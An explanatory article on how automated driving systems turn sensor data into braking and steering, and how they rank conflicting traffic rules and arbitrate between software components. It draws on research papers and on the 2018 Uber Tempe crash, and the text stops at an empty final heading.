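# Conflicting priorities in automated driving, and why faster sensing and reaction can make a wrong decision worse

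## How does an automated car turn sensor readings into braking and steering?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, without a human driver. Robotaxis are its best-known use. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

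An automated car has to satisfy many rules and goals at once. It must keep clear of people, stay in its lane, obey traffic signals, avoid braking so hard that the car behind runs into it, and still get its passenger across town. Usually one manoeuvre satisfies them all. When none does, a priority order determines which rule or goal gives way. Engineers have worked for years to make these cars sense and react faster, because late braking kills people. But if the priority order is wrong, reacting faster only means the car makes the mistake sooner.

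At Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, the software steers and brakes, but a human driver watches the road and must step in when something goes wrong. At Level 4, the automated driving system (ADS) drives without human input, though only in certain places and conditions. Because they drive without human input, Level 4 cars depend heavily on their computers, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Driving Scenario Perception-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

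### From the kerb to the brakes

A car is travelling at 40 mph, about 18 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb some way ahead. The computer cannot respond to her until a sensor takes its next reading. In the systems that Liu, Wang and Zhao examined in *COLA* (2023), cameras delivered 20 to 30 frames a second and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, delivered ten. The lidar could therefore take up to a tenth of a second to record her first step.

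The car then cleans up the raw readings, a step called preprocessing. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports timings from a full-size Level 4 vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving package. Preprocessing took 91 milliseconds (ms) on average, and localization, which works out where the car is on its map, took another 31 ms.

Perception took the longest, 281 ms on the same vehicle, because it combines several jobs. Detection finds that something occupies a patch of road. *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) reports times of 42 ms for one camera detector and 15.5 ms for one lidar detector. Sensor fusion combines the camera, radar and lidar data into one estimate of what is around the car. Tracking links each new detection to earlier ones to build a track, the running record of one object's position, speed and type. *Pylot*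 (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2021) compares several trackers. A light tracker that assumes constant speed between frames runs fast but does badly when one object passes behind another. A heavier one that also compares appearance handles this better but takes longer. Classification supplies the object's type, which in this case should be "pedestrian".

Under a common rule that Liu and colleagues describe, the software starts a track for a new object only after the detectors have found it a set number of times within the last several frames. This persistence check is meant to keep out false alarms, which are detected hazards that do not exist or that need no emergency action. If the rule requires three lidar frames, a pedestrian is in plain view for at least 200 ms while the planner continues to plan for an empty road.

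Prediction extends her track a few seconds into the future. The simplest method in *Pylot* projects her recent movement forward in a straight line at constant speed. Learned predictors allow for several possible futures, or for how people and cars react to each other, and some of them take longer to run. Wan and colleagues put the total time for detection, tracking and prediction above 100 ms, even with most of the computation on graphics processors.

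Planning takes 119 ms on He and Shi's vehicle. A behaviour layer first chooses whether to follow the lane, change lanes or stop. Autoware makes this choice with a state machine, a set of driving modes with rules for switching between them. A pedestrian close by switches the mode from driving to stopping. A conventional design applies its priority order when choosing the manoeuvre, because stopping for the pedestrian may mean blocking a junction or surprising the driver behind. A motion planner then computes the path and speed.

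The last step is actuation, in which the control software converts the path into commands for the brakes and steering. Wan and colleagues measured less than 0.1 ms of computing time for each program involved. *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (2021) describes a typical schedule, in which the software makes a new plan ten times a second and sends the vehicle a command a hundred times a second. Once the brakes engage, a car slowing at a firm 7 metres per second squared still needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph.

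He and Shi's stages add up to 522 ms on average, during which the car covers a little over nine metres. The average is kind to the system. One cycle in a hundred took more than a second, and the worst took 1.4 seconds, or 25 metres. Even these figures leave out the sensor's own capture time and the movement of the brakes. Latency in the full sense is the time from an event in the world to the car's physical response; *Modeling and Scheduling of Fusion Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems (Extended Version)* (2025) uses the same two endpoints to define a "maximum reaction time". For the portion up to the driving decision, Liu and colleagues give a simple sum:

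$$t_{reaction} = t_{sensor} + t_{module} + t_{bubble}$$

The first term is the wait for the next sensor frame, the second is the computing time of all the modules, and the third is the time a frame spends waiting for earlier work to finish.

He and Shi traced 369 of their 522 ms to programs passing messages to one another, which better engineering can shorten. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 74 ms and a worst case of 203 ms for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, on a laboratory computer connected to a simulator. The two set-ups differ too much for a fair comparison, but the gap shows how widely a "typical" delay can vary.

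Zhao and colleagues ran a Level 4 test fleet for three months and found that perception took 74% of computing time. Perception slowed down when obstacles were close and dense, so the car computes most slowly on the kind of street where people step off kerbs. The fleet's cars had to brake hard several times because lidar perception had finished late.

### Who else can reach for the brakes

Commands can also come from outside the main planner. Many designs add a safety checker, a simpler subsystem that monitors the planner and can veto or replace its command. Automatic emergency braking, also found in ordinary cars, has a similar role. Liu and colleagues mention an override that forces an emergency stop when an obstacle comes within a certain distance, such as a metre.

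An automated car also has a fallback for faults and crashes, which tries to bring it to a stable stop called a minimal risk condition. Despite the name, this condition does not guarantee the lowest risk. A car stopped in a live traffic lane meets the definition but may be in more danger than if it kept moving.

Finally, a driverless car can call on remote assistance, in which a distant human supplies information or advice while the car still drives itself. Some arrangements give the human a larger role. Tesla's 2025 robotaxi pilot in Austin had remote operators who could watch the vehicle and potentially intervene, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026).

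When a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, the planner might propose easing around her while the checker calls for full braking. A remote assistant, looking at a picture two seconds old, might report a clear lane. Arbitration is the procedure for deciding which of these competing commands controls the car, and engineers do not always provide one. In 2018 Uber was testing its ADS on Volvo cars that came with their own emergency braking. The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records that the brake module could not assign priority if both systems sent it a braking command. The Volvo system therefore switched off whenever Uber's was driving, also because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other.

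### Priorities written down and priorities learned

The chain of separate stages described so far is a modular design. Its great advantage is that an engineer can look between the stages, find the one that failed and replace it. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) identifies error propagation as a weakness, since a mistake in one module corrupts everything downstream. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that nobody can write rules for an effectively unlimited number of odd situations.

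End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Developers usually train it in two phases, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe. The network first learns to imitate good human drivers. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions, with extra practice on rare and dangerous cases. No one has to write a rule that a pedestrian takes priority over a lane marking. If the network behaves that way, it is because the human drivers did or because the reward favoured it.

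There is a serious argument for training a network to copy human drivers. *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, conceded that modular code was much easier to debug but said that "codifying human values was really difficult". Good drivers can rarely state how they rank the rules, so copying their behaviour may capture more of that ranking than a list would. However, nobody can read the ranking directly from the network, so engineers have to infer it from tests.

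Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. Waymo has moved from many small modules to a few large models but rejects a purely end-to-end design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that fuses the sensor data, alongside a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third component turns both outputs into trajectories, and a separate validation layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo says this layer is also AI-based and tests plans against physical limits and traffic laws.

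Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Axios does not treat the debate as settled. Understanding AI argues that both camps exaggerate their differences. Waymo trains its components jointly, with error signals flowing through all of them, while Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". That seems right. The leading developers now all use large learned models to drive, and they differ in how much inspectable structure they keep and how much independent checking they add. The checking matters a good deal when priorities conflict, because a validation layer is one of the few places where someone can still write an explicit rule.

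Learned models also bring back the problem of delay. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a model called DriveVA on a real vehicle and found a median end-to-end delay of 1.5 seconds, with no plan taking less than 1.4 seconds. The vehicle's controller kept following the newest plan every 10 ms, so the steering did not freeze, but a person who stepped out just after the camera frame would not appear in any plan until well over a second later. The amount of delay a learned model can tolerate depends on its design. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), models with up to 100 ms of added delay still completed more than 90% of their routes. At 200 ms they completed almost none, and collision rates reached 83 to 100%.

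### Three ways to hit a pedestrian

A car may fail to detect a pedestrian who is behind a parked van or in fog too thick for the cameras. No processor can help until she comes into a sensor's view, although another kind of sensor might. After that, avoiding a collision depends almost entirely on how quickly the car responds. Liu and colleagues tested a case in which a hazard emerges from behind cover 3.9 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 km/h. The car hit it unless the whole response took less than about 160 ms.

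An automated car can also detect a pedestrian but misclassify her. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB found that its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each change of label also discarded her tracking history, so the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. A faster lidar would have given the software more frames to classify, and so more chances to change the label and discard the history.

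A car can also judge the situation correctly but rank its options wrongly, which happened in the same crash. With 1.2 seconds left, the software finally placed her in the car's path, but it did not brake. Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres, so they had programmed the system to suppress planned braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the human operator took over. They had also ruled out maximum braking where it could only soften a collision, not prevent it. The car was still doing 39 mph an instant before it struck her. The ranking and perception faults are partly connected, since putting the avoidance of false alarms ahead of braking made some sense only if Uber did not trust its own perception system, and it did not.

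Uber later removed the suppression and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. The company replayed the sensor data from the crash through the revised software and reported that it classified the object correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. These results are weaker evidence because Uber ran the test itself, on a crash it already understood, and had also made other changes to the software. Still, the sensor data were the same, and the time gained was several times the half-second that He and Shi's vehicle needed to compute a response.

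Speed still matters, because a correct judgement can become false during a delay. Gog and colleagues simulated a car moving at 20 metres a second with a pedestrian detector that made no errors, and scored each answer against the scene at the moment the answer arrived. A delay of 35 ms halved the score. Which of these faults does more speed fix: failing to see the pedestrian, misjudging her, or ranking something else above her?

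## What should a car do when it cannot obey every rule at once?

Faster sensing and reaction help least when a car's rules are ranked in the wrong order, so people have to get the order right for several kinds of conflict before the car is on the road.

Two laws can conflict, as when a police officer waves the car through a red light. A law can conflict with avoiding a collision, as when a child runs into the road and the only free space is across a solid white line. Courtesy can conflict with the law when another driver beckons the car forward out of turn. Progress and caution conflict constantly, because a car that waits for a perfectly safe gap may never join a busy road.

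### What road law already ranks

Part of the ranking for conflicting laws already exists in the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty whose members must keep their own road rules in line with it. Under Article 6, instructions from an officer directing traffic take precedence over signs, lights, road markings and all other traffic regulations. Under Article 5, traffic lights take precedence over signs that regulate priority, such as give-way signs, and road users must obey signs, lights and markings even where these appear to contradict the general rules.

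So a car that faces a green light and an officer with a raised arm has to stop. The convention recommends an exception for drivers who can no longer stop safely. But an ADS can follow this ranking only if it recognises the officer. If its perception system labels him an ordinary pedestrian, the car will obey the light even though its ranking is correct.

The legal order of priority also has gaps. Articles 5 and 6 do not rank traffic lights against road markings. Article 7 forbids behaviour likely to "endanger or obstruct traffic", but does not rank caution against progress. If a car is stuck behind a stopped lorry on a road with a solid centre line, then on a literal reading it should wait until the lorry moves, because the line is a marking and outranks the general duty not to obstruct. Many human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and cross the line.

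The right order can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, sorts rules into groups and lets their order change with the scene. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above the rules about road layout, so it may drive against the flow of traffic. At a crowded junction, where hesitation confuses other road users, the rules that keep the car's intentions clear rank higher than usual.

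### Measuring how badly a car breaks a rule

Before engineers can rank traffic rules in software, they have to write them in a form a computer can check. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how researchers have translated parts of the German traffic code into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. In its basic form, such a statement is either true or false, which is enough to detect a breach but does not help a car that must choose between two breaches.

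Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, offered a way to compare them. They were building self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. They treated each rule as a violation metric, a function that gives every possible outcome $x$ a number:

$$r(x) \ge 0$$

A value of zero means full compliance, and a larger value means a worse violation. An outcome includes the car's path and the movements of everyone nearby.

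The metric used to score a violation affects how a car behaves when it has to break a rule. If the metric is 1 for any breach of a 45 km/h speed limit and 0 otherwise, a car that has to exceed the limit for a moment gains nothing by slowing down again. If the metric multiplies the time spent above the limit by the size of the excess, the car still has a reason to keep the breach short and small. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggested using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash will at least brake. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, ruled out maximum braking where that could only soften a collision.

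Minimum-violation planning uses these metrics to choose a manoeuvre. The planner generates possible trajectories, scores each one on every rule, and picks the one that violates the rules least, given their priorities. It does not rule out any trajectory, because sometimes every option breaks a rule and the car must still act.

A metric can tilt a conflict before anyone has ranked anything. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, scored clearance from a pedestrian by the worst moment of the whole trajectory:

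$$\text{violation at time } t = \max\left(0,\ \frac{d_1 + \eta v - d}{d_1 + \eta v_{max}}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the actual distance to the pedestrian, $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{max}$ is its top speed, and $d_1$ and $\eta$ are constants that the engineers choose. The required clearance grows with speed, so a car that slows to walking pace may pass closer without a violation. Lane-keeping violations, unlike clearance violations, are averaged over the trajectory's full duration, so a brief excursion over the line counts for less as the trajectory gets longer. A close pass counts in full however long the trajectory is. The designers may well have wanted this, but it is a judgement about priorities that few people would look for in a formula.

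### A lorry blocks the lane

Suppose a delivery driver has double-parked a lorry and should be back in a minute. The automated car behind can wait, cross the solid centre line into the empty oncoming lane, or squeeze through on the kerb side, where a cyclist has stopped to fix a chain. The car should leave the cyclist 1.5 metres, but the gap allows only half a metre. The numbers below are invented, but each is a violation metric of the kind just described.

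| Option | Clearance shortfall (m) | Distance over the line (m) | Delay (s) | Total cost, line weight 10 | Total cost, line weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 2 | 15 | 35 | 75 |
| Squeeze past the cyclist | 1 | 0 | 10 | 110 | 110 |

The totals come from a weighted sum, which multiplies each violation by a weight and adds up the penalties:

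$$C = w_{clearance}\, r_{clearance} + w_{line}\, r_{line} + w_{delay}\, r_{delay}$$

Lost clearance adds a penalty of 100 per metre, and delay adds 1 per second. With a penalty of 10 per metre for the centre line, crossing it gives the lowest total. If an engineer raises that penalty to 30, the car waits instead, although nothing on the street has changed. The choice switches at 22.5.

The trouble with a weighted sum is that any violation becomes acceptable if it saves enough elsewhere. If oncoming traffic fills the other lane and the delivery takes two minutes, the total penalty is now 120 for waiting and still 110 for squeezing through, so the car drives past the cyclist with half a metre to spare. Each second of delay matters little, but the 110 seconds saved outweigh the clearance penalty of 100. Multiplying the clearance weight by ten only raises the expected wait at which the car will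 squeeze past to about 17 minutes.

A lexicographic order never accepts a worse result on a higher-ranked rule for a better one on lower-ranked rules. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Outcome $x$ beats outcome $y$ if $r_j(x) < r_j(y)$ on the highest-ranked rule $j$ where the two differ. If clearance ranks first, the line second and delay third, the clearance rule eliminates squeezing past and the line rule eliminates crossing, so the car waits. Delay never enters the comparison, so the car would wait even behind a lorry with a broken axle. If delay ranks above the line instead, the car crosses the line.

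But a strict order can give up every lower-ranked rule for a trivial gain on a higher-ranked one. Suppose avoiding delay still ranks above not crossing the line, but crossing would take the car 1.49 metres from a woman on the far pavement, who is also due 1.5 metres. Crossing would leave a shortfall of one centimetre and waiting would leave none, so the car waits, however long the lorry stays. In the weighted sum, that centimetre would have added 1 to the penalty for crossing.

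Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks, which rank rules by a pre-order. Some rules outrank others, some share a rank, and some pairs may have no ranking. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, $x$ does better on a higher-ranked rule.

Suppose a rulebook ranks clearance above both staying in the lane and avoiding delay, but does not rank those two against each other. Waiting and crossing the line are then both better than squeezing past, because squeezing past leaves less clearance, which outweighs any gain in time or lane-keeping. Waiting keeps the car in its lane but causes more delay than crossing, and no higher-ranked rule separates the two, so the rulebook does not determine which to choose.

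Censi and colleagues see this as a strength because a regulator could fix the few priorities that matter to everyone and leave manufacturers to decide the rest. Developers then add rankings until no gaps remain. If every rule ends up with its own rank, the result is a lexicographic order. The paper proves that developers never reverse a preference already in the rulebook when they rank a previously unranked pair, merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere higher can reverse earlier preferences.

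That is a good argument for writing rulebooks in stages, but it assumes that somebody finds every gap. The planner has to choose even when two options are incomparable. If nobody has noticed the gap, the choice between waiting and crossing may depend on which trajectory the software happened to generate first.

The methods also overlap more than their definitions suggest, because merging rules of equal rank usually means taking a weighted sum within that rank. Censi and colleagues did this for a car that had to pass a stationary vehicle and get into the left lane before a junction. They summed penalties for changing lanes too near the junction and for turning sharply, and the planned path changed with the weight on turning.

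Xiao and colleagues avoided explicit weights by comparing the worst score within each rank. In their example, lane-keeping and the speed limit share a rank, and a trajectory whose worst score is 0.35 beats one whose worst score is 0.40. But this compares metres over a line with kilometres per hour over a limit, so the result depends on how the engineers scaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, much as it would depend on explicit weights.

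### What happened when researchers tried them

Censi and colleagues tested these methods on a scene much like the one with the lorry, in which the planner for their Renault Zoe test car had to overtake a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane-keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary, and when the order was reversed, the path stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle. Neither ranking produced a plan to wait, because both put getting past the blockage at the top.

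In another experiment, the researchers made two vehicles suddenly appear in the planner's input, about 12 metres ahead and one in each lane, while the car was doing 9.5 metres a second. When every collision counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and reduced the speed of impact. The researchers then ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which was a harder crash but not the car's fault. There are reasons to want predictable cars that stay in their lanes, but this ranking can make a crash more severe.

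The crash was also unavoidable only because the researchers had limited braking to 3.5 metres per second squared. With firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped in under seven metres. A limit like that outranks every rule, since the planner may not break it even to prevent a collision.

Xiao and colleagues tested a strict priority order of eight rules, some of which shared a rank. Their software first looked for a trajectory that obeyed all of them. If none existed, it relaxed the lowest-ranked rules first, then higher-ranked ones as needed. In one simulated scene, a person had just got out of a parked car. The lowest-ranked rule was a minimum speed, so the software relaxed it first, and the car stopped behind the parked car while obeying every other rule.

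The longer version of the study, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), calls this undesirable and suggests a new rule about reaching the destination, ranked above lane-keeping. The rule would get the car moving again, but inserting it into the middle of the order could reverse decisions in other scenes.

The same order produced a real case of the one-centimetre problem. The researchers hand-drew a trajectory that crossed the lane boundary a little and passed slightly too close to a moving vehicle, a clearance violation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their software rejected it in favour of a trajectory that removed the clearance violation but violated the minimum-speed rule with a score of 0.742. Xiao and colleagues recognised that rejecting trajectories over tiny differences could rule out too many, and suggested a "provisional pass" for borderline cases.

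The car's sensing range also affected its behaviour. Xiao and colleagues found that the car passed a parked vehicle at reduced speed when its software had the whole scene in advance, but stopped under the same ranking of rules when it could sense only 20 metres around itself. To compare the two versions, they had to move the parked vehicle a little out of the way.

Planning with a strict order of rules is also slow. Relaxing rules level by level can require solving several optimisation problems for each plan, and the version with limited sensing took about 0.9 seconds per step on a desktop computer. This was research software and faster code would help, but a car that replans ten times a second has only 0.1 seconds for each plan.

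*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses weights for this reason. Most of the team works at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Their planner solves a single optimisation problem that covers nine families of rules in four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The tiers' weights differ by orders of magnitude. A typical solution took 28 ms and the slowest took 104 ms.

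The paper acknowledges that it gains speed by using weights that only bias the planner towards the higher tiers, so a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. Even collision avoidance is a penalty with a very large weight, which the planner can in principle accept. The penalty grows with the square of the violation, so a breach of one centimetre is penalised a ten-thousandth as much as a breach of one metre. This spares the car the absurd waits of a strict order, but it leaves small safety breaches almost unpenalised. Some of the tier assignments are also debatable. Following distance is in the lowest tier, below comfort, though a separate rule against collisions is in the top one.

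Hajieghrary and colleagues ran the planner in simulation on 150 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded. On sixteen safety and traffic rules, its average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. But its compliance was 2.3 points lower for the speed limit and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface, mostly in scenes where its path strayed far from the human's. The need to plan quickly therefore gives engineers a reason to choose weights, but with weights, a large enough gain in convenience can outweigh a safety violation.

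In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues tried to avoid choosing between combining the rules in a fixed weighted sum and solving for them one level at a time. They point out that, in general, no fixed set of weights reproduces a strict (lexicographic) order. Solving level by level keeps the order, but it settles the top rule without considering the rules below and can get stuck in a poor solution. Their method starts with every rule in one weighted sum and shrinks the weights of the lower rules as the calculation proceeds. The lower rules therefore help to steer the search early on, while the result follows the strict order more closely towards the end.

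On 150 ordinary Waymo scenes, the new method and the level-by-level method tied in 117. In two of the others, the level-by-level method drove the car off the road and stopped. Penlington and colleagues then built 15 variants of a scene in which another vehicle cuts in front of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam, while the lane that vehicle left stays free. Their ranking put arriving on time above lane-keeping, so the car should have changed lanes. The level-by-level method kept the car behind the jam in all 15, while the new method changed lanes in 14 and did better by the ranking in 13.

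It is less clear that a passenger would have preferred it. In one of the two exceptions, the car briefly broke the speed limit, and in the other, the vehicle cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder. Averaged over the 15 variants, the new method also violated the two highest-priority rules, on collisions and on keeping to the correct carriageway, more than the method that stayed put. The experiment shows that the new method can find manoeuvres the older one misses, but not that it is safer in traffic.

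### Can a language model work out the order?

All these methods need somebody to write down the ranking. Some developers hope that a large model with general knowledge of driving could work it out on the spot. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models that accept images as well as text, using multiple-choice questions about simulated driving scenes at five levels of difficulty. The easiest level involved a single traffic rule, and the hardest paired a rule that requires an action with one that forbids it.

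OpenAI's GPT-5 pro did best, scoring 86.9% on single rules but 44.2% on conflicts. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the weakest models scored little higher. Human drivers who answered a sample of the questions got more than 98% right. When Ma and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5 pro rose only to 47.4% on conflicts, so poor vision explains little of the gap. Scores fell further as more rules applied at once. The best of five smaller models reached 60.2% with additional training on the benchmark's own material, prompts to reason step by step and a way to look up the rules.

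These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do much better. Choosing an answer from a list is also a different task from driving. The answer key itself depends on a ranking of the rules, for which the paper cites Chinese traffic law, so a model could understand every rule and still lose marks by ranking them differently. The human scores suggest that the key matches what most drivers expect, so differences in ranking probably explain only part of the failure.

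Somebody has to choose the ranking, whether it goes into a rulebook, a set of weights or an answer key. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their own cars and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs to consider. They proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which leaves far fewer decisions, though rules within a group can still conflict. Apart from human safety at the top, they considered the order of the groups open to debate. They wanted national or global regulation, informed by public discussion, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, and would leave the rest to manufacturers.

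## Which part of the software has the last word?

Even if a planner follows its ranking of rules perfectly, an emergency brake that has no access to that ranking may stop the car. Engineers therefore need arbitration, a way to decide which component controls the car, as well as a ranking. Some arbitration procedures come from research on mobile robots in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Layers and votes

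Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that most researchers in the mid-1980s thought a robot's software should consist of a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. Brooks (1986) instead divided the software by behaviour in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. The bottom layer of his robot kept it from touching anything, the next made it wander about, and a third sent it towards distant places. He called this a subsumption architecture.

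All the layers run at once. A higher layer takes control through suppression, replacing the message on a lower layer's input with its own and blocking that input's usual messages for a fixed time. It can also block an output without replacing it. The lower layer keeps running, so it takes charge again if the higher one stops sending messages. This makes the design robust. Brooks's robot spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room.

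The wiring in Brooks's robot fixed the priority order, but Brooks pointed out that the importance of a goal often depends on the situation. A robot inspecting a railway, for example, should put getting off the tracks first once it hears a train. His robot could also get stuck. If a sonar error put its goal behind a wall, the pull towards the goal and the push away from the wall nearly cancelled out, and the avoidance module issued no command. The robot stayed still until another module detected that it was idle and started looking for a new goal. This is harmless in a laboratory, but a car that stopped in traffic for the same reason would be a hazard.

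*DAMN* (the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation; Rosenblatt, 1997) replaced suppression with voting. Each behaviour scores every possible steering command from −1 to +1. An arbiter multiplies each score by the behaviour's weight, adds up the results and carries out the command with the highest total. It does not average the commands themselves. If one behaviour favoured passing a tree on the left and another favoured the right, the average would steer into the tree.

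Sensible votes can still add up to a bad decision, such as turning late. Suppose obstacle avoidance has a weight of 0.5, road following 0.3 and goal seeking 0.2. Road following and goal seeking both give "straight on" a score of +1. Obstacle avoidance gives it only −0.5, because the obstacle ahead is still distant, so the weighted total is +0.25. If a swerve to the left has a total of +0.10, the vehicle carries straight on until the obstacle is close enough for the avoidance score to fall below −0.8.

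### State machines and arbitration graphs

A state machine like Autoware's avoids both suppression and voting by keeping the car in one driving mode at a time. *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (Orzechowski, Burger and Lauer, 2020) reports that most of the automated cars that did well in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition, or in later test drives on public roads worked this way. But an engineer who adds a mode has to consider how it connects to all the others. Six modes allow up to 30 transitions, and twenty allow up to 380. If the engineers forget a transition, the car can get stuck in a mode that no longer suits the road.

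Orzechowski and colleagues instead used an arbitration graph, an idea from robot soccer. Each manoeuvre is a separate block of software with an invocation condition for starting and a commitment condition for continuing. An arbitrator discards the blocks that meet neither condition, then chooses among the rest by priority, by lowest cost or in a fixed sequence. Arbitrators can be nested. The top arbitrator in this graph ranks emergency manoeuvres first, then parking, crossing junctions, urban driving, highway driving and finally a safe stop. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) also uses a priority arbitrator at the top, with a cost arbitrator for urban driving below it.

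The cost arbitrator is needed because staying in lane has no fixed priority over changing lanes. Orzechowski and colleagues gave each option a cost in kilometres per hour. They started with the negative of its expected speed, then added 10 for each lane change the route would still require and 5 if the option was itself a lane change. At one point on a simulated 5.7 km drive through Karlsruhe, the car was in the left lane and had to turn right ahead. Staying had a cost of −25 + 10 = −15, and moving right had a cost of −33.4 + 5 = −28.4, so the car moved right because that cost was lower. The paper advises using such costs rarely and keeping them simple, because they make blocks depend on one another and are hard to interpret when they mix many goals.

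The quality of the graph's decisions depends on its conditions. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024) deliberately made the invocation condition for a lane change too optimistic. (Spieker, formerly Orzechowski, is one of the design's inventors.) In simulation, the car started to change lanes at 1.9 seconds although another vehicle was approaching fast in the target lane, and the two collided at 5.3 seconds.

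Spieker and colleagues then added a verifier. Each manoeuvre now had to come with a fail-safe trajectory that the car could switch to if something went wrong. The verifier calculated everywhere the other vehicle could be in the worst case and rejected the lane change because its fail-safe trajectory overlapped with that area. The arbitrator took the next best option, staying in lane and slowing down until the other vehicle had passed. Without a verifier, the arbitrator would have relied on each block's own assessment of when it was safe to act.

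### Two correct functions, one crash

Dividing the software into separate blocks lets one team write the lane-change code and another the emergency-braking code. It also makes it easier to miss a feature interaction, in which two functions that are each correct alone produce a wrong result together.

In an example with invented figures, a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a lorry that has stopped in its lane. The next lane is clear ahead, and the nearest vehicle in it is a van 20 metres behind, moving at the same speed as the car. The lane-change function requires a one-second gap to the vehicle behind, and the van is exactly one second behind, so the car starts to move over. When the lorry is 32 metres away, the car needs another 20 metres to get clear of it. But the emergency brake, which measures the distance to anything still in front of the car, triggers at that point and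 brakes at 7 metres per second squared until the car stops.

Either function alone would have prevented a crash. The lane change would have taken the car past the lorry with 12 metres to spare. The emergency brake would have stopped it about three metres short of the lorry, and the van would have passed in the next lane. Together, they put a hard-braking car in front of the van. The van's driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes just as hard, but about 2.7 seconds after the car began to brake, the van is moving about 10 metres a second faster than the car and hits it. The lane-change function had treated the 20-metre gap between them as enough room at a steady speed, but the emergency brake then slowed the car.

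Ranking one function above the other does not solve this. Orzechowski and colleagues put emergency manoeuvres at the top, which is a sensible default, but here it causes the crash. If the lane change had priority, the car would override its emergency brake even when the new lane was blocked. Their lane-change block can also abort and return the car to its old lane if the gap becomes too small, which in this example would steer it back towards the lorry. Uber avoided such conflicts in its test cars by switching off the Volvo brake, but the cars then lost the brake's protection.

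The software has to evaluate the two actions together. The Karlsruhe graph partly does this, because its emergency group compares a full stop with an evasive manoeuvre and picks the one with the lower expected damage. A single planner that scores complete trajectories goes further. It can consider changing lanes while braking hard, and count the van's predicted position against that option. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a planner of this kind that never has to examine more than 10,000 trajectories at once, however far ahead it plans.

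But all the scores depend on the same estimate of what is on the road. If the system isn't tracking the van, it overrates every trajectory that passes through the van's position, and nothing else in the planner will catch the mistake.

### When two options score almost equally

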